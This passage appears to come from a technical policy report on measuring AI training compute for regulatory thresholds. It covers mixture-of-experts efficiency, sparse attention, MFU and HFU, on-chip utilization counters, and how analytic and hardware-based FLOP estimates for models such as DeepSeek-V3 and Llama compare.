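The figures for the two DeepSeek models come from the company's technical report, DeepSeek (2026). All the counts leave out attention.

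A hardware-logged count needs no correction for experts, because idle experts take up no arithmetic time, but the engineer has to calculate MFU from active parameters. Using total parameters for Nemotron would make the MFU ten times too high. This mistake is easy to spot when the true MFU is above 10%, because the calculated value would exceed 100%.

### How much more capability per operation?

Idle experts add no operations to the count, but they improve the model. Different experts can store different knowledge, so the model can learn more than a dense model that performs the same number of operations per token.

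In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage. They define "efficiency leverage" as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a mixture of experts needs to reach the same loss. A leverage of two means the mixture of experts reaches that loss with half the compute.

The researchers, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first found good training settings and a good balance between model size and data for each type of model, then varied one design choice at a time. In the central experiment, they kept the operations per token fixed and changed only the number of experts available, so that the active share ranged from 100% down to 0.8%. The smallest share gave the lowest loss at every budget tested, from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Expert size also mattered, and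 intermediate sizes worked best.

They summarized the results in a formula. With the fitted values, and with logarithms to base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size, leverage is approximately

(A + 0.0163)^(1.23 − 0.076 log C − 0.117 log G + 0.0167 (log G)²),

where A is the active share of experts, C the compute in FLOP and G the granularity, which is higher when the experts are smaller. At the budgets in question the exponent is negative, so a smaller active share gives more leverage. For A = 3.1%, G = 12 and C = 10²², the result is about 7.2.

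To test the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both processed the same trillion tokens, so the dense run took about seven times as many operations. The two models ended with nearly the same loss, and on a broad set of benchmarks the mixture of experts averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0. Individual scores differed far more. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the mixture of experts scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0, while on one programming test the mixture of experts led by 51.8 to 35.4. Sevenfold is therefore a reasonable estimate of the efficiency gain as measured by loss, but not for every skill.

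Nobody has shown how large the advantage is at the scale of frontier training. The formula's exponent depends on compute, so leverage grows with the budget. The same design would have a leverage of about 14 at 10²⁵ FLOP, but that budget is more than four orders of magnitude beyond the main experiments. Clark and colleagues (2022) earlier concluded that the advantage fades in larger models. Tian and colleagues attribute this finding to the study's fixed amount of training data, which left the mixtures of experts undertrained. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that extra experts may, under some conditions, mainly multiply efficiency by a constant rather than steepen the curve, in which case leverage would stay roughly level as budgets grow.

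The direction of the effect is much less controversial. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) also found lower loss with more experts at equal compute, in models with 0.3 to 1 billion active parameters. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. At any fixed 6ND, predicted loss kept falling as the inactive share of parameters rose, up to 98.5%, the limit of their data.

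With such extreme designs, the chips spend more time moving data between experts and less on arithmetic. Sarkar and colleagues modelled a small cluster of B200 chips running for five days. Once the inactive share exceeded 96%, the cluster could no longer perform as many operations as the scaling law called for. When chip time was fixed instead of operations, a less extreme model achieved a loss 0.031 lower. Two models can therefore rank differently by operation count than by chip-hours.

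### Attention that skips most of the context

DeepSeek-V4 avoids most of the computation that full attention requires at long contexts. One type of layer merges the stored information about neighbouring tokens into fewer entries. Each new token then attends to a selection of these entries and a small window of the most recent tokens. Another type of layer compresses the context much more heavily and attends to all the compressed entries.

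Selection changes the attention term from 6LTd to about 12Lkd, where k is the number of entries that each token attends to, so the term no longer grows with the context length T. In a standard model of width 16,384 with a context of 1,048,576 tokens, full attention adds 533% to the parameter FLOPs. If each token attended to only 2,048 entries, attention would add about 2%. The actual saving is smaller because the software still has to scan the compressed context to select the entries, and that work grows with T.

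DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10%. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the saving compared with full attention would be larger.

These percentages describe inference and cannot be applied directly to the training total, since training on shorter sequences leaves less attention computation to save. They are also in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", so the company adjusted for precision. A count that weights all operations equally, regardless of precision, could give different percentages.

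Attention may still determine whether V4-Pro's training run crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's parameters account for 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pretraining, which is 3% short. Even sparse attention could make up the difference, and so could the reinforcement learning that followed. 6ND is too rough for a case this close, so a regulator would need to know how the attention layers work and how long the training sequences were.

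### Should only active operations count?

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers count only active parameters in a mixture of experts and only non-zero ones under 2:4 sparsity. This is arithmetically correct, because counting multiplications that the chip skips would make an analytic total higher than the number of operations the hardware performed.

However, the rule would be safer if it excluded an operation only when the chip skips it. A zero weight does not always save work. According to Hu and colleagues, all earlier research on 2:4 training only simulated the speedup, which means that the chips performed the full set of multiplications. The same problem arises with intermediate values. *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) studied models in which 85–98% of these values in the feed-forward layers become zero during training, without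 any pruning. A developer who left out every multiplication by zero could therefore shrink the declared total of an ordinary run.

Sparsity also complicates the conversion from chip-hours to FLOPs. For 2:4 sparsity, Erben and colleagues advise substituting "the according peak", which most readers would take to mean the doubled one. That peak includes skipped multiplications, so unless the utilization figure leaves them out, the result will include the operations that the rule excludes. Using the dense peak, and counting only performed operations in the utilization, avoids this.

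A correct count still says less about capability than it seems to. Erben and colleagues write that both kinds of sparsity reduce costs "while maintaining model capabilities", which is too generous to 2:4 sparsity and too vague about mixtures of experts. Tian and colleagues' pair of models shows the difficulty:

| Way of counting | Mixture of experts | Dense model of similar ability |
|---|---|---|
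| Active parameters | 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| Total parameters | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |

Compared with a dense model of equal capability, the mixture of experts looks seven times weaker if we count active parameters and almost three times stronger if we count total parameters. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on active operations therefore allows a more capable model if the developer uses a mixture of experts. Developers already have a reason to use this design regardless of the threshold, because it saves them money.

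Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that sparse training and similar advances make FLOP thresholds futile, because performance does not always track computational cost. Their example of sparse training comes from small image classifiers, and the reported average saving of "200%" in operations cannot be right, since a reduction cannot exceed 100%. The mixture-of-experts results suggest a less drastic conclusion. Loss still falls predictably as compute grows within one design, but the capability gained per operation varies between designs.

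A regulator could allow for this if developers declared total and active parameters alongside the FLOP figure. The parameter counts would at least distinguish Nemotron from a dense model with the same FLOP count. But they would not justify multiplying the FLOP count by a fixed factor, because the best available estimate of that factor comes from training runs thousands of times smaller than those the law covers.

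## How much of a chip's peak speed does training achieve?

In most training runs, chips perform fewer than half of the operations they could in theory, and the fraction varies a lot between runs.

### MFU and HFU

Google introduced model FLOP utilization in its 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. The definition starts from how fast a cluster gets through training text:

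MFU = (R × F) / (n × P),

where R is the number of tokens the cluster processes per second, F the FLOP that the model's mathematics requires per token, n the number of chips and P the peak throughput of one chip. HFU has the same denominator, but F is then the number of operations that the chips execute per token, including repeated ones.

Suppose a training step requires 600 trillion FLOP and a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s finishes it in 1.5 seconds. MFU and HFU are both 40%. If the developer recomputes the whole forward pass, the chip executes 800 trillion FLOP. If the extra work fits into time when the chip would have been idle, the step still takes 1.5 seconds, so HFU rises to 53% and MFU stays at 40%. If there is no idle time to fill, the step takes 2 seconds, so HFU stays at 40% and MFU falls to 30%.

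Real runs are closer to the second case. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* gives step times for a model of GPT-3's size on 64 A100 chips, whose 16-bit peak is 312 trillion FLOP/s. The paper reports MFU and HFU only for its own method, which recomputes very little, but the step times imply the values for full recomputation:

| | Full recomputation | Selective recomputation |
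|---|---|---|
| Time per step | 18.13 s | 13.75 s |
| MFU | 39% | 51.4% |
| HFU | about 52% | 52.8% |

Judged by HFU, the two set-ups are equally efficient, although one of them trains the model about 30% faster.

Google trained PaLM on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips and reached an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8% of the BF16 peak. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on simulating training systems, repeats these figures. The difference between the two percentages means that the chips executed a quarter more operations than the model required.

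To calculate MFU, a developer first has to count the required operations from the architecture. Multiplying chip time by peak throughput and that MFU returns the same count, including any mistake in it. The hardware formula is therefore an independent check on a declaration only if the utilization comes from another source, such as counters on the chip or experience with similar runs.

### Waiting for data

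A chip can only calculate with numbers that have arrived from its memory. An H100 reads or writes about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Adding two BF16 numbers and storing the result moves six bytes for one operation, so a step made up of only such additions cannot exceed 0.1% of the chip's BF16 peak. Large matrix multiplications come much closer to the peak because the chip uses each number thousands of times. Multiplying two 4096-by-4096 matrices takes about 30 microseconds of data movement and about 139 microseconds of arithmetic, and the chip can do both at once.

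This is why normalization and other simple steps account for a far larger share of running time than of operations, and why MFU tends to fall when a developer switches to a faster format. Suppose matrix multiplications take 60% of the time in each training step of a BF16 run with an MFU of 40%. If FP8 halves that time and leaves the rest unchanged, the step becomes 30% shorter. The chips perform more operations per second, but they reach only 29% of the FP8 peak.

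Chips also wait for each other. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips exchange intermediate results during each training step. At the end of the step, they combine their proposed changes to the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, they must also send each token to the chips that hold its experts. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication would have taken about as long as the computation, but DeepSeek hid most of the delay by processing one group of tokens while sending another.

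Communication uses part of the chip even when it is hidden behind computation. DeepSeek trained on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules, with less than half the bandwidth between chips in the same server. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 20 of the chip's processors handled communication during training. An H100 has 132 processors of this kind, and if the H800 has the same number, up to about 15% of them were unavailable for matrix multiplication.

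Adding chips usually makes these losses worse. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, it kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy of the model processed half as many sequences per step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says MFU fell from 43% to 41% because of this reduction. A single slow chip can also delay thousands of others, because they all have to finish a step before the next step starts.

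### Pipelines, padding and failures

Developers often place successive groups of layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. The last chip has nothing to do until the first tokens reach it, and the first chip runs out of work before the last has finished. To shorten these waits, which engineers call the pipeline bubble, the software divides each batch into smaller micro-batches. With p stages and m micro-batches, *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* gives the idle fraction as

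(p − 1) / (p + m − 1).

With 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, chips are idle 48% of the time. With 64 micro-batches, that falls to 19%. Giving each chip several thinner groups of layers from different parts of the model also reduces idle time, and Meta used this method for Llama. In DeepSeek's more elaborate schedule, chips were idle for 2.06 seconds of a 19.9-second step, or about 10%.

Small or awkwardly sized matrices also waste operations, because the chip multiplies matrices in rectangular tiles of fixed size and the software pads any partly filled tile with zeros. With tiles of 128 rows, a matrix of 130 rows needs two tiles, and almost half of the work is on padding. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, measured this overhead on Nvidia's H100 and GB200 chips. For matrices of at least 4096 rows and columns, it averaged 2–3% if the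 dimensions were multiples of 128 and about 5% if they were arbitrary. Below 512, it could exceed 50%. On-chip counters count the padding as work, but an HFU calculated from a formula normally leaves it out, so two engineers can report different HFUs for the same training run.

A reported MFU may leave out time lost to failures. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. After a failure, the job restarts from the last saved copy and repeats the lost work. Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If its reported MFU of 41% covers only the time when the run was making progress, as seems likely, the average over all allocated chip-hours could be as low as 37%.

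It is difficult to say how much each cause contributes in a particular run. *MLSYSIM* reproduces Llama's utilization by multiplying 93%, which accounts for communication between chips and pipeline waiting, by 42%, which combines the effects of the speed of individual calculations, slow chips, uneven workloads, overheating and pauses for saving. The result, 39.1%, is within Meta's reported range, but most of the loss comes from the 42% factor, which the simulator does not break down.

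### Generating text during training

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is much less efficient than ordinary training, where the chip processes all the tokens of a text at once because it already has them. Each generated token depends on the previous one, so the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every new token.

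When generating one answer in BF16, the chip reads two bytes for each weight and performs two operations with it. At an H100's memory speed, this limits the chip to 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. Generating 64 answers together uses each weight 64 times per read and raises the ceiling to 22%, but the chip also reads stored information about the earlier tokens of each answer, which lowers the ceiling. Answers also differ in length, so some chips finish early and wait.

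Zhao and colleagues call generation speed a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning. Better software can help a lot. Meta more than doubled the speed at which Llama 3 generated candidate answers by managing memory more flexibly. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports a roughly tenfold gain in training efficiency from a system that runs different models on separate chips at the same time, but gives no utilization figure for this stage.

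Generation hardly affected DeepSeek-V3's total compute, because everything after pretraining and context extension took only 5,000 of 2.788 million chip-hours. But if a developer spent a third of its chip-hours on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the rest on pretraining at 40%, average utilization would be 30%. Applying the pretraining figure to all chip-hours would then overstate total compute by a third.

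### What developers report

The Llama 3 figures are easy to interpret because Meta states the speed, the format and the peak. Later reports tend to omit at least one of these. For Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta announced 390 trillion FLOP/s per chip in FP8 on 32,000 chips and described this as high utilization, but didn't give a percentage or name the chip. If the chip was an H100, that speed is 39% of its BF16 peak but only 20% of its FP8 peak.

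Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists H100-hours and token counts for the two smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, which each have 17 billion active parameters. Scout processed about 40 trillion tokens in 5 million H100-hours and Maverick about 22 trillion in 2.38 million, so 6ND gives average speeds of 227 and 262 trillion FLOP/s per GPU.

| Run | Main format | FLOP/s per chip | Share of H100 BF16 peak | Share of H100 FP8 peak |
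|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8,192 chips | BF16 | 430 trillion | 43% | does not apply |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 chips | BF16 | 400 trillion | 41% | does not apply |
| Llama 3.1 405B, long sequences | BF16 | 380 trillion | 38% | does not apply |
| DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 385 trillion | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | FP8 | 390 trillion | 39% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, from 6ND | probably FP8 | 262 trillion | 26% | 13% |
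| Llama 4 Scout, from 6ND | probably FP8 | 227 trillion | 23% | 11% |

The values in the last two rows are probably too low. 6ND leaves out the computation for attention, which could be substantial for Scout because Meta pretrained it with a context of 256,000 tokens. Meta also trained Maverick on Behemoth's predictions, and the chip-hours may include some of the computation used to produce them.

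The FP8 runs performed no more operations per second than Llama 3.1 405B did in BF16, so the format alone is a poor guide to a chip's speed. The comparison doesn't rule out a speedup from FP8, because the FP8 models are all mixtures of experts, which need more communication and use smaller matrices.

These are also flagship runs, on which developers spend a lot of effort. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA examined 608 of the company's training jobs on H100s from August and September 2025. The jobs' average MFU was 25% of the BF16 peak. The nine jobs on 5,888 chips averaged 13.6%, while the 49 jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%. Assuming 40% for one of the largest jobs would overestimate its operations almost threefold.

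Some reported values were wrong. For a 288-chip job that trained a mixture of experts, the software reported an MFU of 54%, apparently one of the best in the fleet. It had counted operations as if the experts worked on 2,048 values per token, but the model first compressed these to 512. With the correct operation count, the MFU was 18%.

Mixed formats make the choice of peak harder. In a 2026 paper, Pedersen and colleagues describe a run on 6,144 GB200 chips that used FP4, FP8 and BF16 for different operations. They calculated an effective peak by dividing the total number of operations by the shortest time in which the chip could perform them all, with each at the peak of its own format:

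P = (F₁ + F₂ + …) / (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …),

where F₁ is the number of operations in the first format and P₁ its peak. A GB200 can reach about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and four times that in FP4. If 80% of the operations are in FP4 and the rest in BF16, the effective peak is 6,250 trillion. A simple weighted average would give 8,500 trillion, which is too high because the chip spends half of its minimum time on the slower fifth of the work.

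During debugging, the developers sometimes switched this run to BF16 alone. The chips still performed roughly the same number of operations per second, but MFU rose because the peak in the denominator was lower. The paper plots MFU only relative to the run's average, so outsiders cannot use it to convert the run's chip-hours into FLOP.

### DeepSeek-V3, from chip-hours to FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of the hardware formula because DeepSeek published both sets of inputs. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million H800-hours. The analytic count is

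6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The chip-hours amount to 9.59 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. Dividing the total training FLOPs by this figure gives an average of 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The H800 has the same dense BF16 and FP8 peaks as the H100, so this average is 35% of the BF16 peak and 17% of the FP8 peak.

Zhao and colleagues report higher speeds for the same model, 385 or 432 trillion FLOP/s, because they include attention. The 432 figure includes every pair of tokens in the context, while the 385 figure includes only the half that a language model uses. Since the two halves are equal, the difference of 47 trillion is also the speed at which the chips performed the required attention operations. Subtracting it from 385 leaves 338 trillion for the parameters, almost exactly what 6ND gives. Including attention raises the pretraining count to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

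The paper also gives utilization as 38.9% or 43.7% of the BF16 peak, although DeepSeek ran most of the matrix multiplications in FP8. Measured against the FP8 peak, 38.9% becomes 19.5%. Neither peak is quite right, because DeepSeek kept attention and a few other parts in higher precision than FP8. If attention, about 12% of the operations, ran in BF16 and the rest ran in FP8, the effective peak was about 1,770 trillion FLOP/s and utilization was about 22%.

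An outsider who had only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilization. Epoch AI suggests 30% for large language models, Llama 3 achieved about 40%, and the European Commission assumed 50% in its H100 example. The result depends even more on the peak:

| Assumption | Estimated training compute | Relative to 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the BF16 peak | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.87 |
| 40% of the BF16 peak | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.15 |
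| 30% of the FP8 peak | 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 |
| 40% of the FP8 peak | 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 |
| 50% of the FP8 peak | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 |

Typical utilization figures come mostly from BF16 runs and do not apply to the FP8 peak, which is twice as high. Someone who knew that DeepSeek had used FP8 and applied a typical figure to the FP8 peak would therefore get a worse estimate than someone who wrongly assumed BF16. For an FP8 mixture-of-experts model on this generation of chips, about 20% of the FP8 peak would be a better guess, though it is based on very few runs.

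DeepSeek probably calculated its total of 2,664,000 H800-hours from a rate instead of adding up logged hours, because the total is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens times its stated rate of 180,000 H800-hours per trillion. DeepSeek says that it never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model because of a problem with the training itself, but the total may leave out time the cluster spent idle after hardware failures. If so, a log of every allocated hour would show a somewhat larger total and a lower average utilization.

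### A busy chip can do little arithmetic

Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, displays a "GPU utilization" figure that differs from MFU. It is the share of recent time during which at least one program was running on the chip. A program that keeps only one of an H100's 132 processors busy produces a reading of 100%, as does a communication routine that is waiting for data from another chip.

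The two measures can differ widely during text generation. *From Words to Watts* (2023), a study of language models' energy use, reports an average processor utilization of 98% for four A100s running a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, which generated 64 answers at a time. But an A100 reads about 2 trillion bytes per second, or a trillion 16-bit weights, and performs 128 operations per weight when generating 64 answers. Its speed therefore could not exceed 128 trillion FLOP/s, or 41% of its peak, and was probably much lower.

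Pedersen and colleagues found that a team training a robotics model on 256 H100s had left a debugging option on, which made the software check every exchange between chips over a slow connection. The circuits that multiply matrices were idle for most of each step, and removing the option raised their utilization 2.5 times. A measure of how much of the time the chips were busy could have stayed high throughout, because it counts waiting routines as running.

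If DeepSeek had used a busy-time reading of 98% and the FP8 peak in the European Commission's hardware formula, it would have declared 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining. That is almost six times the analytic count and well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, though the run's actual compute was far below that threshold.

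## Can chip-hours and hardware logs give a reliable count?

The hardware formula, C = N × L × H × U, multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the peak throughput of one chip and the utilization. A percentage error in one term therefore becomes the same percentage error in the total, and errors in several terms compound.

| Term | Example of a mistake | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
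| N | Assuming 16,384 chips for a run that spent half its time on 8,192 | 33% too high |
| L | Including 10% downtime when U covers only productive time | 11% too high |
| H | Using the FP8 peak for a BF16 run | 100% too high |
| H | Calculating an H100's peak from the wrong clock speed | 8% too high |
| U | Assuming 40% when the chips reached 25% | 60% too high |

An engineer who made all five mistakes would report about five times the true compute. The clock-speed mistake is easy to make because an H100's circuits have different maximum speeds. Its general-purpose circuits run at up to 1,980 MHz, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that its tensor cores, which multiply matrices, reach only 1,830 MHz in BF16 and FP8. The published peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s is based on the lower speed.

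Utilization is usually the least certain term. A developer knows from its invoices how many chips it used and for how long, and the datasheet gives the peak throughput, provided the engineer picks the right number format. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual range of MFU for language models, so an outsider who assumes 40% may report between two-thirds of and twice the true figure. If chips and time are each uncertain by 5% and utilization by 25%, and the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by about 26%. With the 30% margin that the European Commission (2025) allows, a declaration that assumes 40% is acceptable only if actual utilization was between 28% and 52%.

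Averaging can cause an error even when every input is correct. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 16,000 chips for 60 days at 40% utilization, then runs reinforcement learning on 4,000 chips for another 60 days at 10%. On average, the developer used 10,000 chips at 25% utilization for 120 days. Multiplying these averages gives a total that is 26% too low, because the larger cluster also had the higher utilization. The true figure is 36% above the reported one, which is outside the Commission's margin.

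The European Commission avoids this problem by telling providers to apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips, then add the results. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept aggregates such as average utilization and total runtime, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour and logs for every chip would be unwieldy. Such aggregates are reasonable within one training phase, but not across phases that differ as much as these two.

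### Chip-days times peak is a ceiling

The Frontier Model Forum's shortcut of multiplying chip-days by peak throughput leaves out utilization, so it gives only an upper bound. That bound can still show that a model is below a compute threshold. An H100 would need 2.8 million hours at peak BF16 throughput to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, or 1.4 million hours at peak FP8 throughput. A developer that used fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours therefore can't have crossed the threshold on those chips.

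The shortcut gives an upper limit only if the engineer uses the peak of the fastest format in the run. At 30% of its FP4 peak, a GB200 performs 3,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is more than its BF16 peak of about 2,500 trillion. An engineer who used the BF16 peak for that run would calculate an upper limit a sixth below the real count.

### Using MFU makes the formula circular

If U is the developer's own MFU, the hardware formula just reproduces the analytic count, because the number of chips and their peak throughput cancel out.

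A false declaration could therefore pass a comparison of the two methods. If a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens but declares 10 trillion, the analytic count halves. If the true MFU was 40%, the developer would calculate 20% from the false count, and the hardware formula would then give the same false total. An MFU of 20% would not look suspicious, since Pedersen and colleagues found an average of 25% across NVIDIA's own training jobs.

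### What on-chip counters record

Nvidia's data-centre chips contain counters that can measure utilization without relying on the token count or the architecture. Nvidia's *Profiling*, a guide to its monitoring software, defines "tensor activity" as the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active, averaged over the chip and a time interval. A reading of 20% could mean that a fifth of the chip's processors were active all the time or that all of them were active a fifth of the time. Tensor activity is a much better guide to arithmetic than the busy-time figure in nvidia-smi, because a routine that is only waiting for data counts as busy but does not use the tensor cores.

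Tensor activity still has to be converted into operations. Pedersen and colleagues first adjust it for clock speed, since a slower chip completes fewer cycles per second. They call the result overall FLOP utilization, or OFU:

OFU = tensor activity × (clock speed / maximum clock speed).

Multiplying OFU by the chip's peak gives operations per second. If an H100's tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and run at 1,464 MHz, OFU is 0.5 × 1,464 / 1,830, or 40%. That is about 396 trillion FLOP/s in BF16.

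The clock adjustment can be large. When Pedersen and colleagues ran a big BF16 matrix multiplication continuously on an H100, the chip's power and temperature controls held the clock to an average of 1,352 MHz, 74% of the maximum. At that speed, the chip could have performed only 731 trillion FLOP/s, even with its tensor cores active in every cycle. In an example from NVIDIA, a test program on an A100 produces a tensor activity of 93%, but the chip performs about 253 trillion FLOP/s, or 81% of its peak. A reduced clock speed probably explains the difference.

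Numeric format enters the calculation only when the engineer chooses the peak throughput. A chip performs twice as many operations per active cycle in FP8 as in BF16, but the counter records one active cycle either way. The H100 in the example would be performing 791 trillion FLOP/s if it were working in FP8. Pedersen and colleagues describe OFU as "precision-agnostic", which is convenient for finding inefficient jobs in a large fleet. But an auditor who wants a FLOP total needs to know the format, which neither the counter nor a log of chip-hours records.

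Nsight Compute, a more detailed Nvidia profiler, can count the operations in a particular format, and Pedersen and colleagues used it in their tests. Such profilers slow the program down and developers have to set them up for each job, so they suit a short sample better than a run of several months. Profiling a few training steps could show what share of operations uses each format, and the continuous counters could cover the rest of the run, as long as the developer didn't change the training recipe afterwards.

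The logs can also be hard to total and may contain gaps. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) explains that one of Nvidia's interfaces calculates its readings from continuously running counters, so they include even short bursts of work. But software cannot retrieve the raw counter values, so an auditor would have to reconstruct the total from a stored series of percentages and clock speeds. According to Nvidia, administrators may also need to pause the monitoring software while they use another profiler, and it returns blank values until they resume it. A gap in the log may therefore result from ordinary profiling, but training could also have gone unrecorded during that time.

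### How well do counters recover the number of operations?

Pedersen and colleagues began with matrix multiplications, where they could calculate the true utilization. For each combination of chip and format, they ran 500 multiplications of random dimensions for five minutes each. Before correction, the average error ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, mainly because the chips padded matrices with zeros and the counters included that work. After they corrected for padding, at least 95% of the estimates in every format, including FP4, were within two points of the true utilization. At 40% utilization, a two-point error is 5% of the count. The researchers knew the format in every test, so they did not test how well counters work without that information.

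OFU and MFU matched less closely in real training jobs. Across the 608 H100 jobs in the study, OFU averaged 25.0% and MFU 25.1%, but within a single job the two differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, about a quarter of either average. Their correlation was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

Errors in the analytic counts were part of the problem. The correlation rose to 0.78 when Pedersen and colleagues excluded 82 jobs whose training software had miscounted operations. Some of these jobs trained hybrid models with several kinds of layer, but the software counted every layer as a standard one. It reported an MFU of 24.5%, while the counters gave 15.6%. For later jobs on a similar model with corrected software, the two figures agreed to within a percentage point.

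The evidence doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that large disagreements consistently came from wrong analytic counts. For the 288-chip job described in the previous section, the counters showed 26%, while even the corrected MFU was only 18%. One in six of the jobs that remained after the exclusions still had a discrepancy of more than ten points.

OFU and MFU agreed better on the large jobs, which matter most for regulation. For jobs on 768 chips or more, the average difference in each size group was between 2% and 12% of the MFU. On the mixed-format run with 6,144 GB200 chips, which the researchers followed for 711 hours, the two differed by less than one percentage point on average. These errors are well within the Commission's 30% margin. For the mixed-format run, though, the researchers had the developers' own record of how many operations used each format.

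Recomputation makes hardware counters show higher utilization than MFU, and better software won't remove the difference. A team at NVIDIA trained a model for generating images and videos on 256 GB200 chips and reported an MFU of 26%, but the counters showed 34%. The team's formula had left out the recomputed forward pass, and including it raised the figure to 33%. The usual definition of MFU excludes recomputation, so 26% was correct, although Pedersen and colleagues treat the omission as an error. The counters were measuring something close to HFU. A developer who used the counter reading in the hardware formula would declare about 30% more operations than the Commission and the Forum ask for.

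Counters also include any other work the chips did. The European Commission lets providers leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, but wants them to include the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. All of these may run on the same cluster, so the developer needs a record of which job was running when. If the developer generated the data with another company's model, the computation ran on that company's chips and does not appear in the developer's logs. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators avoid excluding particular techniques, because hardware logs cannot separate them.

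### Twenty-three models counted both ways

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. In a regression, one set of estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.897).

The high R² is weak evidence that the two methods give the same count, because R² would be 1 even if one method always gave exactly twice the result of the other. A high value shows that both methods separate large runs from small ones, which is fairly easy when the models in a sample vary widely in size.

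The standard deviation of 0.68 is more informative than the average of 1.4. Erben and colleagues treat the 1.4 as the ratio of the higher estimate to the lower, which cannot be less than 1. With that average, the standard deviation could be 0.68 only if the estimates for some models differed by more than a factor of two. This conflicts with the report's statement elsewhere, from earlier work by Epoch AI, that the methods differ by at most a factor of two. The sample also includes only models with unusually good disclosure, so the estimates for a typical closed model would probably differ more.

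The report proposes that developers declare both estimates and that regulators compare their geometric mean, the square root of their product, with the threshold. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower one, so both estimates are within about a fifth of the final figure. An annex to the report recommends the harmonic mean instead. The choice hardly matters for ordinary discrepancies, but when one estimate is ten times the other, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is only 1.8 times.

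Declaring both estimates is a good idea, but averaging them is less convincing. If a developer has an exact analytic count and only a rough guess at utilization, the average is worse than the analytic count alone. Averaging also rewards a developer for understating one estimate. Suppose the hardware estimate is an honest 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer understates the analytic count as 0.6 × 10²⁵. The geometric mean is 0.85 × 10²⁵, which is below the EU's threshold. When the gap between the estimates is large, a regulator could instead ask for the inputs and use the higher figure until the developer explains the gap.

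Erben and colleagues also suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, which would catch only the crudest false declarations. They acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot detect fraud if the developer supplies all the inputs. The circular use of MFU makes this weakness worse because false inputs can agree perfectly.

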